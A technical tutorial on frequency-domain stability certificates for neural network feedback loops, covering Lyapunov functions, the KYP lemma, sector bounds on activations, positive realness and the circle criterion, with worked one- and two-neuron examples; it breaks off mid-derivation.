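# Frequency-domain certificates for neural network stability: the Kalman-Yakubovich-Popov lemma, positive realness and the circle criterion

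## What a stability certificate says and the tools it needs

A stability certificate for a neural network is a mathematical proof that a feedback loop containing the network comes to rest from any starting point. A recurrent network is a loop by itself, because its hidden state affects how that same state changes. A feedforward network becomes part of a loop when it controls something. For example, a network might use a drone's tilt to set the rotor thrust, which in turn changes the tilt. Training and simulation cannot prove that the loop always settles, because training fits the network to a finite set of trajectories and simulation tests one starting point at a time.

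These certificates come from control theory. They rely on a network being linear except for its activation functions, which are scalar functions such as tanh or ReLU, max(0, v). Engineers can analyze a linear system through its response to sine waves. The Kalman-Yakubovich-Popov (KYP) lemma, from the early 1960s, turns a condition on that response into a proof that the whole loop, made up of the linear part and the activation functions, is stable.

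### States, equilibria and kinds of settling

The state of a system is the list of numbers that fixes its future, and a state equation gives the state's rate of change, h' = f(h). The smallest useful example is a recurrent network with one neuron:

h' = −h + tanh(wh).

The term −h is a leak that pulls the state towards zero, and w is the weight of the neuron's connection to itself. An equilibrium is a state where the rate of change is zero, and h = 0 is an equilibrium for every w.

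"Settling" has several meanings, and certificates differ in which one they prove. Narendra and Taylor (1973), in *Frequency Domain Criteria for Absolute Stability*, call an equilibrium stable if trajectories that start close enough to it stay as close as one likes, attractive if nearby trajectories converge to it, and asymptotically stable if it is both. An equilibrium can be attractive without being stable, as in a two-variable system constructed by the mathematician R. E. Vinograd. All three properties can be local. Scholl (2026), in *A Lyapunov-Based Perspective on Absolute Stability*, calls an equilibrium locally attractive when trajectories converge from some region around it, and globally attractive when they converge from every state.

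The strongest of these properties, and the usual goal, is global exponential stability. It holds at an equilibrium h* if there are constants M ≥ 1 and α > 0 such that, from every starting point,

|h(t) − h*| ≤ M e^(−αt) |h(0) − h*|.

The equation h' = −h has this property with M = 1 and α = 1. Kuznetsov, Lobachev and colleagues (2020) use "global" less strictly in *The birth of the global stability theory and the theory of hidden oscillations*, calling a system globally stable if every trajectory tends to the set of equilibria, however many there are. The one-neuron network with w = 2 is globally stable by that definition, although it has three equilibria and the starting point determines which one the state reaches. What a certificate guarantees therefore depends on which definition its theorem uses.

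### Why linearising is not enough

The quickest way to study an equilibrium is to linearise, replacing the right-hand side with its tangent. Near zero, tanh(wh) is close to wh, so h' ≈ (w − 1)h, and small deviations die out when w < 1. This result holds only for sufficiently small deviations, and the calculation does not determine how small they must be.

The case w = 2 shows the limitation. Besides zero, the network then has equilibria at about +0.96 and −0.96. Linearising at +0.96 gives a decay rate of about 0.83, but a state that starts at −1 converges to −0.96 instead. With an activation that grows faster than tanh, trajectories can even diverge. For example, if w = 1/2 and v + v³ replaces tanh(v), the linearisation at zero is the same as for tanh, h' ≈ −h/2. But the full equation is now h' = −h/2 + h³/8, and every trajectory that starts above 2 diverges to infinity.

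A Lyapunov function gives a global answer. It is a function V of the state that is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and falling along every trajectory. For the one-neuron network V = h² will do. Its rate of change is

V' = 2hh' = −2h² + 2h tanh(wh).

tanh(wh) has the same sign as wh and is never larger in magnitude. If 0 ≤ w < 1, then h tanh(wh) ≤ wh², so V' ≤ −2(1 − w)V and |h(t)| ≤ e^(−(1−w)t) |h(0)|. If w is negative, then h tanh(wh) ≤ 0, so V' ≤ −2V. Neither bound requires h to be small, so the state converges from every starting point. At w = 1 the linearisation gives h' ≈ 0, which doesn't determine whether the state converges. V still falls, so the state does converge, but near zero h' is about −h³/3 and the approach is slower than any exponential.

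In more than one dimension V must satisfy a further condition, which E. A. Barbashin and N. N. Krasovsky introduced in 1952: V has to grow without bound as the state moves away in any direction. Kuznetsov and colleagues reproduce their example of what happens otherwise:

x₁' = −2x₁/(1 + x₁²)² + 2x₂,
x₂' = −2(x₁ + x₂)/(1 + x₁²)²,

with V = x₂² + x₁²/(1 + x₁²). This V is positive away from the origin and falls along every trajectory. But its second term never exceeds 1, so a state can travel outwards along x₁ for ever while V creeps down. A trajectory from (10, 1) does exactly that: x₁ grows by about 2 per unit of time, and x₂ loses only about half a percent of its value over the whole journey.

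Quadratic functions V = hᵀPh avoid this problem when P is positive definite, meaning that P is symmetric and hᵀPh > 0 for every nonzero h. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) gives V = h₁² + h₂² + (h₁ + h₂)². A symmetric matrix is positive definite exactly when all its eigenvalues are positive, and this one has eigenvalues 1 and 3. If V' ≤ −2αV, the state decays at rate α with M = √(λₘₐₓ/λₘᵢₙ), where λₘₐₓ and λₘᵢₙ are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of P. In this example, M = √3.

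### The linear part and its frequency response

Finding P by trial works for one neuron and fails for a hundred. The frequency-domain route starts by cutting the loop at the activation. For the one-neuron network this gives a linear system with input u and output v,

h' = −h + u, v = wh,

and the feedback u = tanh(v). Feeding the linear system an input e^(st) produces, once transients have died away, the output G(s)e^(st) with G(s) = w/(s + 1). G is the transfer function. For the general linear part h' = Ah + Bu, v = Ch it is G(s) = C(sI − A)⁻¹B. Its poles are the values of s at which it blows up, here only s = −1, and they are always eigenvalues of A. When every eigenvalue of A has a negative real part, the linear part left to itself returns to zero, and control theorists call A Hurwitz.

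The frequency response is G evaluated on the imaginary axis, which is G(iω) = w/(1 + iω) in the example. It describes what the linear part does to a sine wave of frequency ω. With w = 1 and ω = 1, the output wave has 0.71 times the amplitude of the input and lags it by an eighth of a cycle.

With n activations, G(iω) is an n × n complex matrix, so we need to define "positive" for such matrices. A matrix is Hermitian if it equals its conjugate transpose, which is written with a star. An example is the matrix with rows (2, i) and (−i, 2). Hermitian matrices have real eigenvalues, in this example 1 and 3 again, so the definition of positive definite carries over unchanged. G(iω) is seldom Hermitian, so we use G(iω) + G(iω)*, which always is. For one neuron, this sum is twice the real part of G(iω), or 2w/(1 + ω²).

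### One proof for a whole class of activations

The argument with V = h² used only the fact that tanh(v) lies between 0 and v, which is also true of ReLU and many other functions. Such a condition is called a sector bound, and this one defines the sector [0, 1]. A loop is absolutely stable for a sector if its equilibrium is globally asymptotically stable for every activation in that sector.

An electrical circuit shows why such a broad claim can be easy to prove. *The Circle Criterion and Input-to-State Stability* (Jayawardhana, Logemann and Ryan, 2011) gives the example of a capacitor, an inductor and a nonlinear resistor in parallel. Let x₁ be the current through the inductor (inductance ℓ), x₂ the voltage across the capacitor (capacitance c), and r(x₂) the current that the resistor draws. Then ℓx₁' = x₂ and cx₂' = −x₁ − r(x₂). The stored energy V = ½ℓx₁² + ½cx₂² changes at the rate −x₂r(x₂).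 If the resistor never supplies power, so that x₂r(x₂) ≥ 0, the energy cannot grow, whatever the exact shape of r.

The same device works for networks, with a quadratic V in place of the energy. Write u for the output of the activation. Membership of the sector [0, 1] is then the single inequality u(v − u) ≥ 0. For the one-neuron network choose V = (1 − w/2)h². Multiplying out gives

V' = −u(wh − u) − (u − h)² − (1 − w)h².

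The first term is zero or negative because of the sector condition, the second is minus a square, and the third is negative when w < 1 and h ≠ 0. The activation enters only as a number u that obeys one inequality, so the proof holds for every function in the sector, even one that changes with time. Scholl builds her theory on the general form of this step. If the derivative of V is at most minus the quadratic expression that defines the sector, for every possible u, then the same V works for every activation in the sector. With many neurons, finding such a V means solving a linear matrix inequality in P, which standard software can do.

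By contrast, it can be impossible to decide stability exactly for one particular activation. Blondel, Bournez and colleagues (1999) proved that global asymptotic stability is undecidable for saturated linear systems, meaning that no algorithm can give the right answer for all of them. These systems multiply the state by a matrix and clip the result at each time step, so they are recurrent networks with a clipping activation. They run in discrete time, so the theorem does not transfer directly to differential equations.

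Covering a whole class has a cost, which is that a test may fail on a loop that is perfectly stable. The lecture notes *Absolute stability* contain a good example. With the activation fed back with a plus sign, its linear part is

G(s) = −4/((1 + s)(1 + s/2)(1 + s/3)).

The circle criterion, the basic frequency test for sectors, certifies this loop for every sector [0, k] with k up to about 1.16. If the activation is a constant gain, u = kv, the loop is stable for every k from 0 up to 2.5. For sectors [0, k] with k between those two values, the circle criterion cannot certify the loop, but that is not evidence of instability.

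### From Lur'e to Kalman

The theory grew out of work on machines. In 1877 I. A. Vyshnegradsky linearised the equations of a steam engine with a Watt governor, the spinning-ball device that regulates its speed. He conjectured that the stability conditions he derived were enough for the engine to settle from any initial state. A. A. Andronov and A. G. Maier proved the conjecture for that system in the 1940s.

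In 1944 A. I. Lur'e and V. N. Postnikov identified the general form, now called a Lur'e system, in which a single nonlinear function is fed back to a linear system. They proposed to prove its stability with a Lyapunov function V made of a quadratic form plus the integral of the nonlinearity. Narendra and Taylor also credit them with posing the absolute stability problem, which is to find conditions on the linear part that guarantee stability for a whole class of nonlinearities.

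Checking every constant gain in the sector is not enough to guarantee stability for the nonlinearities in it. M. A. Aizerman raised the question in 1949, and Krasovsky published a two-variable counterexample in 1952 whose solutions tend to infinity. R. E. Kalman's 1957 version, which also restricts the slope of the nonlinearity, has counterexamples too. Some of these contain what Kuznetsov and colleagues call hidden oscillations, which no trajectory starting near an equilibrium reaches. They compute one in a model of a damper against wing flutter, where trajectories that start close to rest stay close to it, while those that start further out approach a permanent oscillation. Simulating such a system only from small disturbances would make it look stable.

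Lyapunov functions could settle such questions, but at the first world congress of the International Federation of Automatic Control, in 1960, Barbashin remarked that the known ways of constructing them were not effective enough for concrete systems. At the same congress, V. M. Popov, a Romanian engineer, presented a criterion first published in 1959 that needed only the frequency response of the linear part and no Lyapunov function. Aizerman had doubts and asked a young researcher, E. N. Rosenwasser, to find the gap in the proof, but Rosenwasser confirmed that the criterion was valid.

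Popov's 1961 paper, the one most authors cite, proved half of the link between the two methods by showing that the frequency condition holds whenever a Lyapunov function of Lur'e and Postnikov's form exists. V. A. Yakubovich proved the converse in 1962, with the first version of the KYP lemma. Kalman's 1963 paper *Lyapunov Functions for the Problem of Lur'e in Automatic Control* proved a stronger version that allows equality in the frequency condition, and gave a procedure for computing the Lyapunov function. Yakubovich and Kalman both treated a single nonlinearity. In 1964 F. R. Gantmakher and Yakubovich, and independently Popov, extended the lemma to several nonlinearities, which any real network needs.

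Several researchers developed the circle criterion. Narendra and Taylor trace its first appearance to Rosenwasser, who proved a special case with a quadratic Lyapunov function in a 1963 paper. J. J. Bongiorno obtained another case in the same period, for time-varying linear gains. K. S. Narendra and R. M. Goldwyn, J. Kudrewicz, I. W. Sandberg and G. Zames all published versions in 1964, some using Lyapunov functions and others treating the loop as an operator on signals.

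### The order of work

Certifying a loop follows the same route today. The first step is to split the loop into a linear part, described by A, B and C, and the activations, which act in feedback. For the one-neuron network, A = −1, B = 1 and C = w.

With one activation in the sector [0, 1] and a Hurwitz A, the circle criterion requires the real part of G(iω) to stay below 1 at every frequency ω. For the neuron, this condition is w/(1 + ω²) < 1, which holds for all ω exactly when w < 1.

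A passed test already proves stability, but building the Lyapunov function is still useful because P gives an explicit decay rate. The function also helps when an activation obeys its sector bound only near the equilibrium. Scholl points out that the Lyapunov argument then still yields a result for a region of starting points.

A numerical solver returns a rounded P, so the proof requires a separate check that the rounded matrix is positive definite and satisfies the inequality.

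A loop that fails the test may still be stable, and a test that uses more of what is known about the activations may certify it. Popov's criterion, for instance, assumes that the activations do not change with time. On the third-order loop above, it certifies every sector [0, k] with k below 2.5, which closes the gap left by the circle criterion.

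## Writing a neural network loop as a linear system with activations in feedback

The frequency tests apply to loops of the form

h' = Ah + Bu, v = Ch + Du, u = σ(v),

where σ acts on each entry of v separately. The matrix D, called the feedthrough, is the part of v that responds to u at once, without passing through the state h. It adds a constant to the transfer function, G(s) = C(sI − A)⁻¹B + D, and in simple recurrent networks it is zero.

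To bring a network into this form, we stack the inputs of all its activations in one vector v and their outputs in another vector u. The remaining terms are linear or constant, so we can read the matrices off the equations. Both vectors have one entry per neuron, so they can be long. *Strengthened Circle and Popov Criteria and the analysis of ReLU neural networks* (Richardson, Turner and Gunn, 2024) gives this as the reason standard tests become conservative or computationally demanding on networks.

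Sign conventions differ between sources. Scholl, like many textbooks, subtracts the nonlinearity, so that u = −σ(v). Her results apply to the form above if −G replaces G.

### Recurrent networks

Erichson, Azencot and colleagues (2020), in *Lipschitz Recurrent Neural Networks*, study the continuous-time network

h' = Ah + σ(Wh + Ux + b),

where x is the input, U and W are weight matrices and b is a bias. The activations receive v = Wh + Ux + b, and their outputs enter h' directly. So B = I, C = W, D = 0 and G(s) = W(sI − A)⁻¹. While x is constant, Ux + b is only a constant offset in v, and a change of coordinates below removes it.

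Two older models have A = −I. The firing-rate network h' = −h + σ(Wh + b) has B = I and C = W. The Hopfield network h' = −h + Wσ(h) + b applies the weights after the activation, so B = W and C = I. Both have G(s) = W/(s + 1), so a test that depends only on G gives the same result for both.

Scholl points out that the choice of B and C is not unique. One could set C = I and treat the whole map from h to σ(Wh) as the nonlinearity. This is also valid, but each output then depends on several inputs, so the bounds on individual neurons no longer apply directly.

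In discrete time the form is h_{k+1} = Ah_k + Bu_k. The plain recurrent network h_{k+1} = σ(Wh_k + Ux_k + b) has A = 0, B = I and C = W. The transfer function is G(z) = C(zI − A)⁻¹B, and the frequency response is G evaluated on the unit circle z = e^(iω). All eigenvalues of A must lie inside that circle, instead of in the left half-plane as in continuous time.

Computers run continuous-time networks in steps, and a certificate for the differential equation does not cover the stepped version. Erichson and colleagues train their networks with several schemes, including Euler steps of length Δt, which turn A into I + ΔtA and B into ΔtI. The neuron h' = −h + tanh(−3h) settles at zero from every starting point, but Euler steps of length 1 turn it into h_{k+1} = tanh(−3h_k), which ends up alternating between about +0.995 and −0.995 from any nonzero starting point. Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues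 (2026) prove in *Contracting Neural Networks* that, for firing-rate and Hopfield networks, every W that passes their discrete-time test also passes the continuous-time one.

### A plant controlled by a two-layer network

Now let h be the state of a machine, such as a drone, and let q be the input that drives it, such as the rotor thrust. Engineers call the machine the plant. Suppose it obeys h' = Aₚh + Bₚq, and a network with two hidden layers computes q from h:

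v₁ = W₁h + b₁, u₁ = σ(v₁),
v₂ = W₂u₁ + b₂, u₂ = σ(v₂),
q = W₃u₂ + b₃.

Stack v = (v₁, v₂) and u = (u₁, u₂). The plant receives only u₂, so B = (0, BₚW₃). Only the first layer reads the state, so C has the block rows W₁ and 0. The second layer reads the first without any delay, and that is the feedthrough: D has block rows (0, 0) and (W₂, 0). The transfer function has the block rows

(0, W₁(sI − Aₚ)⁻¹BₚW₃) and (W₂, 0).

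*Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Yin, Seiler and Arcak, 2020) stacks a controller with any number of layers in this way for a discrete-time plant. *Stability-Certified Imitation Learning for Boundary Control of Reaction–Diffusion PDEs* (2026) applies the method to a network that controls a reaction–diffusion equation.

Here A is the plant's own matrix. An inverted pendulum falls over without its controller, so its A is not Hurwitz. No test for the whole sector [0, 1] can succeed on such a plant, because that sector includes the activation that always outputs zero, which leaves the plant uncontrolled. These plants need tighter bounds that hold only for a limited range of v, so the certificate covers only a region of starting points.

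Feedthrough also raises a question that does not come up when D = 0, which is whether the equations determine v at all. At each instant v has to solve

v − Dσ(v) = Ch + constant.

A loop is well-posed if this equation has exactly one solution for every right-hand side. A single ReLU neuron that receives its own output with weight 1, so that D = 1, gives a loop that is not well-posed. The left-hand side is then v − max(0, v) = min(0, v), which is never positive, so there is no solution when the right-hand side is positive. When the right-hand side is zero, every v ≥ 0 is a solution.

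Guiver and Logemann (2025), in *Well-posedness of Lur'e systems with feedthrough*, give an example of how this affects trajectories: h' = −h + f(v) and v = h + f(v), where f(v) = v(1 − v) between −1/2 and 1/2 and is constant on either side of that interval. When 0 < h < 1/4, the second equation has three solutions: v = √h, v = −√h and, on the constant part of f, v = h − 3/4. From h(0) = 1/4, one trajectory stays at 1/4, while another reaches zero at time ln 2 and remains there. Since f is continuous and has bounded slopes, this non-uniqueness comes from the feedthrough alone.

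A feedforward controller does not have this problem. Its D is strictly block lower triangular, so each layer depends only on earlier layers, and one can compute v₁, then u₁, then v₂, and so on. *Implicit Deep Learning* (2019) states more generally that strictly triangular matrices are well-posed for every activation that acts entry by entry.

### Moving the equilibrium to zero

The Lyapunov arguments need an equilibrium at zero and an activation whose graph passes through the origin. Biases and inputs usually spoil both. Suppose the loop has an equilibrium h*, with activation inputs v* and outputs u* = σ(v*). Subtracting the equilibrium equations from the loop equations gives, for the deviations h̃ = h − h*, ṽ = v − v* and ũ = u − u*,

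h̃' = Ah̃ + Bũ, ṽ = Ch̃ + Dũ, ũᵢ = σ(ṽᵢ + vᵢ*) − σ(vᵢ*).

The matrices are unchanged and the constants are gone, but each neuron now has its own activation, because vᵢ* differs from neuron to neuron.

A bound on slopes deals with all of these shifted activations together. Call σ slope-restricted to [k₁, k₂] if every chord of its graph has a slope in that range:

k₁ ≤ (σ(a) − σ(b))/(a − b) ≤ k₂ for all a ≠ b.

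With b = vᵢ* and a = vᵢ* + ṽᵢ, the middle term becomes ũᵢ/ṽᵢ, so the shifted activation lies in the sector [k₁, k₂] wherever the equilibrium is.

A sector bound on the activation σ around the origin may not hold around another equilibrium. GELU is vΦ(v), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Since Φ lies between 0 and 1, GELU lies in the sector [0, 1] around the origin. But GELU falls from −0.05 at v = −2 to −0.16 at v = −1. The chord between these points has slope −0.11, so GELU leaves the sector when it is shifted to an equilibrium at v* = −2.

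| Activation | Formula | Slope range | Where the slope is extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | tanh(v) | 0 to 1 | 1 at v = 0 |
| ReLU | max(0, v) | 0 to 1 | 0 for v < 0, 1 for v > 0 |
| Leaky ReLU, 0 < a < 1 | max(av, v) | a to 1 | a for v < 0, 1 for v > 0 |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e^(−v)) | 0 to 1/4 | 1/4 at v = 0 |
| GELU | vΦ(v) | about −0.13 to 1.13 | v = −√2 and v = √2 |

The sigmoid lies in no sector around the origin because its value at zero is 1/2. After the shift to v* = 0, it becomes ½tanh(v/2). *Stability Analysis of Soft Sensor-Based Control Systems* (Hilgert and Schwung, 2025) uses this identity to replace sigmoids with tanh. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) lists the sigmoid's slopes as between 0 and 1, which is valid, but the upper bound can be tightened to 1/4.

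A test for the sector [0, 1] also works for any other sector [k₁, k₂] if we substitute u = k₁v + (k₂ − k₁)û, where û lies in the sector [0, 1]. When D = 0, this substitution replaces A with A + k₁BC and B with (k₂ − k₁)B. For the sigmoid, it divides G by 4. For GELU in the network of Erichson and colleagues, A becomes A − 0.13W and B becomes 1.26I.

### The bounds as quadratic inequalities

A stability proof with a quadratic Lyapunov function can use the activation only through inequalities that are quadratic in u and v. From here on, u and v are deviations from the equilibrium.

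The crudest inequality is a norm bound. If every slope lies between −γ and γ, then |u| ≤ γ|v|, or

γ²vᵀv − uᵀu ≥ 0.

For tanh and ReLU, the norm bound holds with γ = 1. It also holds for −tanh, so it ignores the sign of the activation. The neuron h' = −h + tanh(−10h) converges to zero from every initial state, but replacing tanh with −tanh gives h' = −h + tanh(10h), which has three equilibria. An argument that uses only the norm bound would apply to both neurons, so it cannot certify either as globally stable.

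The sector [0, 1] keeps the sign. Summing its inequality u(v − u) ≥ 0 over the neurons gives

uᵀ(v − u) ≥ 0.

The sum is weaker than its parts, because it also admits a bank of activations in which neuron 1 breaks its bound while neuron 2 has slack to spare. Since each term is nonnegative by itself, one may multiply it by any positive weight λᵢ before adding. With Λ the diagonal matrix of these weights,

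uᵀΛ(v − u) = Σ λᵢuᵢ(vᵢ − uᵢ) ≥ 0.

Λ is called a diagonal multiplier. Because Λ enters linearly, a solver can search for it together with P, so the weights don't have to be known in advance. Λ adds only one unknown per neuron. Gokhale and colleagues give the version for a general slope range, (u − k₁v)ᵀΛ(k₂v − u) ≥ 0.

*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* adds inequalities that couple neurons with the same σ, and applies them to differences between two inputs. The coupled inequality is false for ReLU. Suppose the input of neuron 1 rises from 0 to 1 and that of neuron 2 rises from −2 to 0. The outputs rise by 1 and 0. The change at neuron 1 minus the change at neuron 2 is then +1 in the outputs and −1 in the inputs, a ratio of −1, which is outside [0, 1]. Anyone checking a certificate that compares trajectories, or one shifted to a nonzero equilibrium,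 should therefore check that its Λ is diagonal.

### When there is an equilibrium, and when the input varies

So far we have assumed that an equilibrium exists. Erichson and colleagues also assume this, and prove that trajectories converge to the equilibrium.

If A is invertible, as every Hurwitz matrix is, an equilibrium satisfies h* = −A⁻¹Bu* up to a constant, and substituting this into the equation for v gives

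v* − G(0)σ(v*) = constant.

This is the well-posedness equation with G(0) in place of D, so one test serves for both. Let M stand for either matrix. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, cite the result that, for M = D, the solution exists and is unique if some positive diagonal Λ satisfies

2Λ − ΛM − MᵀΛ ≻ 0,

where ≻ 0 means positive definite. Uniqueness follows from the multiplier inequality. If there were two solutions, their differences would satisfy Δv = MΔu, and so ΔuᵀΛ(MΔu − Δu) ≥ 0. The test makes the left side negative unless Δu = 0. For the network of Erichson and colleagues M = −WA⁻¹, and for the one-neuron network M = w, so the condition is w < 1.

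The choice of weights in Λ affects which networks pass the test. *Lipschitz Bounded Equilibrium Networks* (2020) gives the example of a matrix M with rows (0, m₁₂) and (0, m₂₂). With Λ = I, the test requires 4(1 − m₂₂) > m₁₂², which limits the strength of the connection m₁₂ between the neurons. If Λ can be chosen freely, the test requires only m₂₂ < 1, and m₁₂ can take any value.

When the test fails, whether an equilibrium must exist depends on the activation. For tanh and sigmoid, one always exists if A is invertible, because σ is bounded and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem applies, but there may be several. A ReLU network may have none. For example, h' = −h + max(0, h + 1) is always positive, since it equals 1 for h ≥ −1 and −h for h < −1.

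The analysis so far assumes that the input x is constant. Erichson and colleagues write that x may vary arbitrarily in time, but their definition of an equilibrium requires a point where h' = 0 at all times, and such a point generally doesn't exist when the input varies. For example, the neuron h' = −h + tanh(h/2 + sin t) has no equilibrium.

What survives is a comparison between two trajectories that receive the same input. Subtract one from the other and Ux + b cancels:

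Δh' = AΔh + BΔu, Δv = CΔh + DΔu.

The slope restriction puts Δu and Δv in the same sector as before, so a quadratic V that certified convergence to an equilibrium now certifies that the two trajectories approach each other. A system whose trajectories approach each other exponentially is called contracting. Revay and colleagues describe such models as forgetting their initial conditions exponentially. The input then determines the trajectory the network settles to, and this trajectory need not be constant.

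### Networks with gates or attention

Some common networks multiply signals together, and no choice of A, B, C and D can absorb a product. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is one. It updates its state by

h_k = h_{k−1} + z_k ⊙ (c_k − h_{k−1}),

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, c_k is a candidate for the new state, and the gate z_k is a sigmoid of the old state and the input. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) has more gates of the same kind.

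Hilgert and Schwung argue that the GRU's gates rule out Lur'e-Postnikov Lyapunov functions. These functions contain the integral of the activation, but a gated product depends on several variables, so its integral generally changes with the path. Hilgert and Schwung therefore replace the update gate with a trained vector that stays constant over time, and add the remaining gate signal to the candidate's input where the GRU would multiply it. They report that the modified cell predicts the remaining life of jet engines about as accurately as GRU and LSTM.

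Their objection does not apply to a purely quadratic V, which contains no integral. With such a V, one could treat z_k as an unknown gain between 0 and 1, which the sector [0, 1] covers. But this class includes a gate stuck at 0, where the state never changes (h_k = h_{k−1}), so no certificate can cover the whole class. Ruling out that case requires a positive lower bound on the gate, and hence limits on its inputs.

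Other papers keep the gates and use norms to prove input-to-state stability, meaning that the effect of the initial state fades and a bounded input keeps the state bounded. *On the stability properties of Gated Recurrent Units neural networks* (2020) derives sufficient conditions on the weights of a GRU, and notes that the condition for comparing two trajectories might be very conservative. *Infinity-norm-based Input-to-State-Stable Long Short-Term Memory networks* (2025) does the same for LSTM layers with bounded inputs. Conditions like these use only the sizes of the weight matrices, so they cannot take advantage of signs that help stability, such as that of a neuron that inhibits itself.

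Attention, the central operation of the transformer, is harder still. It compares each item in a sequence with the others by a dot product, turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, and averages the items with those weights. Softmax satisfies a quadratic inequality of the kind above, but the items appear in both the scores and the average. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, prove that this map has no finite bound on its slopes when the inputs are unbounded.

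One remedy is to alter the transformer. Kim and colleagues replace the dot product with a distance, which gives a finite bound. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) notes that this bound still depends on sequence length, and describes LipsFormer, a design that also replaces the normalisation and the residual connections.

Another approach is to restrict the signals. In *Stable Transformer-Actor-Critic Model Predictive Control*, Marino, Modugno and Cognetti (2026) use a transformer to tune a drone's controller. They assume bounded inputs and require a product of weight norms to stay below 1, which ensures that the transformer's response to a difference in inputs remains bounded. Their bound on attention grows in proportion to the length of the input history, so a longer history means a tighter limit on the weights.

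Bin Mohaya, AL-Sunni and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Optimal Control with Transformers*, settle for statistical bounds on the performance of a transformer that imitates the optimal controllers of many linear plants. From simulated runs on 28 systems, they bound the probability that the transformer's cost exceeds the optimum by more than a stated margin, and every bound is below 3.1% at 95% confidence. These bounds apply to runs of a fixed length from a stated distribution of starting points. They also derive a region that trajectories cannot leave, but only under an assumed bound on the transformer's error there.

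### A two-neuron example

One neuron is too simple to tell a good test from a poor one. The smallest useful example has two, in the network of Erichson and colleagues with no input or bias:

h₁' = −h₁ + 1.6h₂ + σ(wh₁),
h₂' = −h₂ + σ(wh₂).

So A has rows (−1, 1.6) and (0, −1), B = I and C = W = wI. Inverting sI − A gives the transfer function

G(s) = w [[1/(s + 1), 1.6/(s + 1)²], [0, 1/(s + 1)]],

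with each inner bracket a row. Neuron 2 drives neuron 1 through the entry 1.6, and nothing comes back.

Because this connection is one-way, the exact stability condition can be derived by hand. If w < 1, neuron 2 is the one-neuron network and decays exponentially for every activation in the sector [0, 1]. Neuron 1 is then a copy of the same network with a disturbance 1.6h₂ that decays to zero, so it decays too. If w ≥ 1, the activation u = v belongs to the sector and gives h₂' = (w − 1)h₂, which does not decay. The loop is therefore absolutely stable for the sector exactly when w < 1, and a test that proves stability only up to a smaller w is conservative by the difference.

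## Testing the loop by its frequency response: positive realness and the circle criterion

Frequency tests for feedback loops rest on an energy argument from circuit theory. The loop settles if the linear part always absorbs more energy than the activations can feed back to it, and the frequency response G(iω) shows whether this condition holds.

### Passive circuits and positive real functions

Suppose a source drives an electrical network through its two terminals. Let a(t) be the current that flows in and b(t) the voltage across the terminals. The network then absorbs power a(t)b(t). The network is passive if the total energy it absorbs up to any time is never negative, whatever the source does. Networks of resistors, capacitors and inductors are passive, but a battery is not.

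The transfer function from current to voltage is the impedance Z(s). Parseval's theorem converts an integral of a product over time into an integral over frequency, and the total energy becomes

∫ a(t)b(t) dt = (1/π) ∫₀^∞ Re Z(iω) |â(ω)|² dω,

where â, the Fourier transform of a, gives the amount of each frequency in the current. A source can put nearly all its current near one frequency, so passivity requires Re Z(iω) ≥ 0 at every ω. Smith and Maciejowski (2011), who derive the formula in their lecture notes *Circle and Popov Criteria*, explain that sinusoidal currents and voltages can then never be more than 90 degrees out of phase.

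For example, a one-ohm resistor in parallel with a one-farad capacitor has Z(s) = 1/(s + 1). Its real part at s = jω is 1/(1 + ω²), which is positive because the resistor turns energy into heat at every frequency. The capacitor alone has Z(s) = 1/s, whose real part is zero for all ω ≠ 0 because it returns all the energy it stores.

The real part does not settle the matter by itself. The function 1/(1 − s) has the real part 1/(1 + ω²) too, but it has a pole at s = 1, so its response to a brief input grows without limit. The definition therefore also restricts the poles. A square transfer function F with real coefficients is positive real if

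- no pole of F has a positive real part;
- F(iω) + F(iω)* has no negative eigenvalue at any ω where iω is not a pole;
- every pole on the imaginary axis, or at infinity, is simple, and its residue (the matrix that multiplies 1/(s − iω₀) near the pole, or s for a pole at infinity) is Hermitian with no negative eigenvalue.

*Foundations of negative imaginary systems theory and relations with positive real systems* (Ferrante, Lanzon and Ntogramatzidis, 2014) gives these conditions. The impedances of a capacitor, 1/s, and an inductor, s, both satisfy them. By a classic theorem, a network is passive exactly when its impedance is positive real.

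### Several meanings of "strictly positive real"

Passivity does not guarantee that a loop settles. An ideal capacitor connected to an ideal inductor oscillates forever, although both are passive. Proving that a loop settles requires a strict version of passivity, and textbooks define several that are not equivalent.

Except for the last, the definitions of strict positive realness below require every pole to have a negative real part and F(iω) + F(iω)* to be positive definite at every finite ω. They differ in what they require as ω → ∞, where many transfer functions tend to zero. Smith and Maciejowski add no condition there, a version that Ferrante and colleagues call weak. Their strong version adds that the smallest eigenvalue of F(iω) + F(iω)* must not shrink faster than 1/ω². Apart from degenerate cases, this is equivalent to F(s − ε) being positive real for some ε > 0. *Finding the nearest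 positive-real system* (2017) uses "extended strictly positive real" when the limit F(∞) + F(∞)* is itself positive definite. *Complete Solution to the General Robust Strictly Positive Real Synthesis Problem* requires the numerator and denominator to have equal degree. Guiver and Logemann (2022), in *The circle criterion for a class of sector-bounded dynamic nonlinearities*, use "strongly positive real" to mean that F − εI is positive real for some ε > 0, which allows poles on the imaginary axis, as in 1 + 1/s.

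| Definition | 1/(s + 1) | (s + 3)/((s + 1)(s + 2)) | (s + 2)/(s + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and Maciejowski, strict | passes | passes | passes |
| Ferrante and colleagues, strong | passes | fails | passes |
| *Finding the nearest positive-real system*, extended | fails | fails | passes |
| *Complete Solution to the General Robust Strictly Positive Real Synthesis Problem*, strict | fails | fails | passes |
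| Guiver and Logemann, strong | fails | fails | passes |

The middle function is an example from Ferrante and colleagues. Twice its real part is 12/((ω² + 1)(ω² + 4)), which is positive but falls like 1/ω⁴. Replacing s by s − ε, for any ε > 0, makes the real part negative at high enough frequencies.

This difference can cause a certificate to fail if its theorem comes from one source and its numerical test from another. The circle criterion needs the extended version, as its derivation shows.

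### From the sector inequality to a frequency test

Suppose that A is Hurwitz and that the activations lie in the sector [0, 1]. Then, for any positive diagonal Λ, the inequality uᵀΛ(v − u) ≥ 0 holds at every instant. Integrating it from 0 to T gives

∫₀ᵀ uᵀΛ(v − u) dt ≥ 0.

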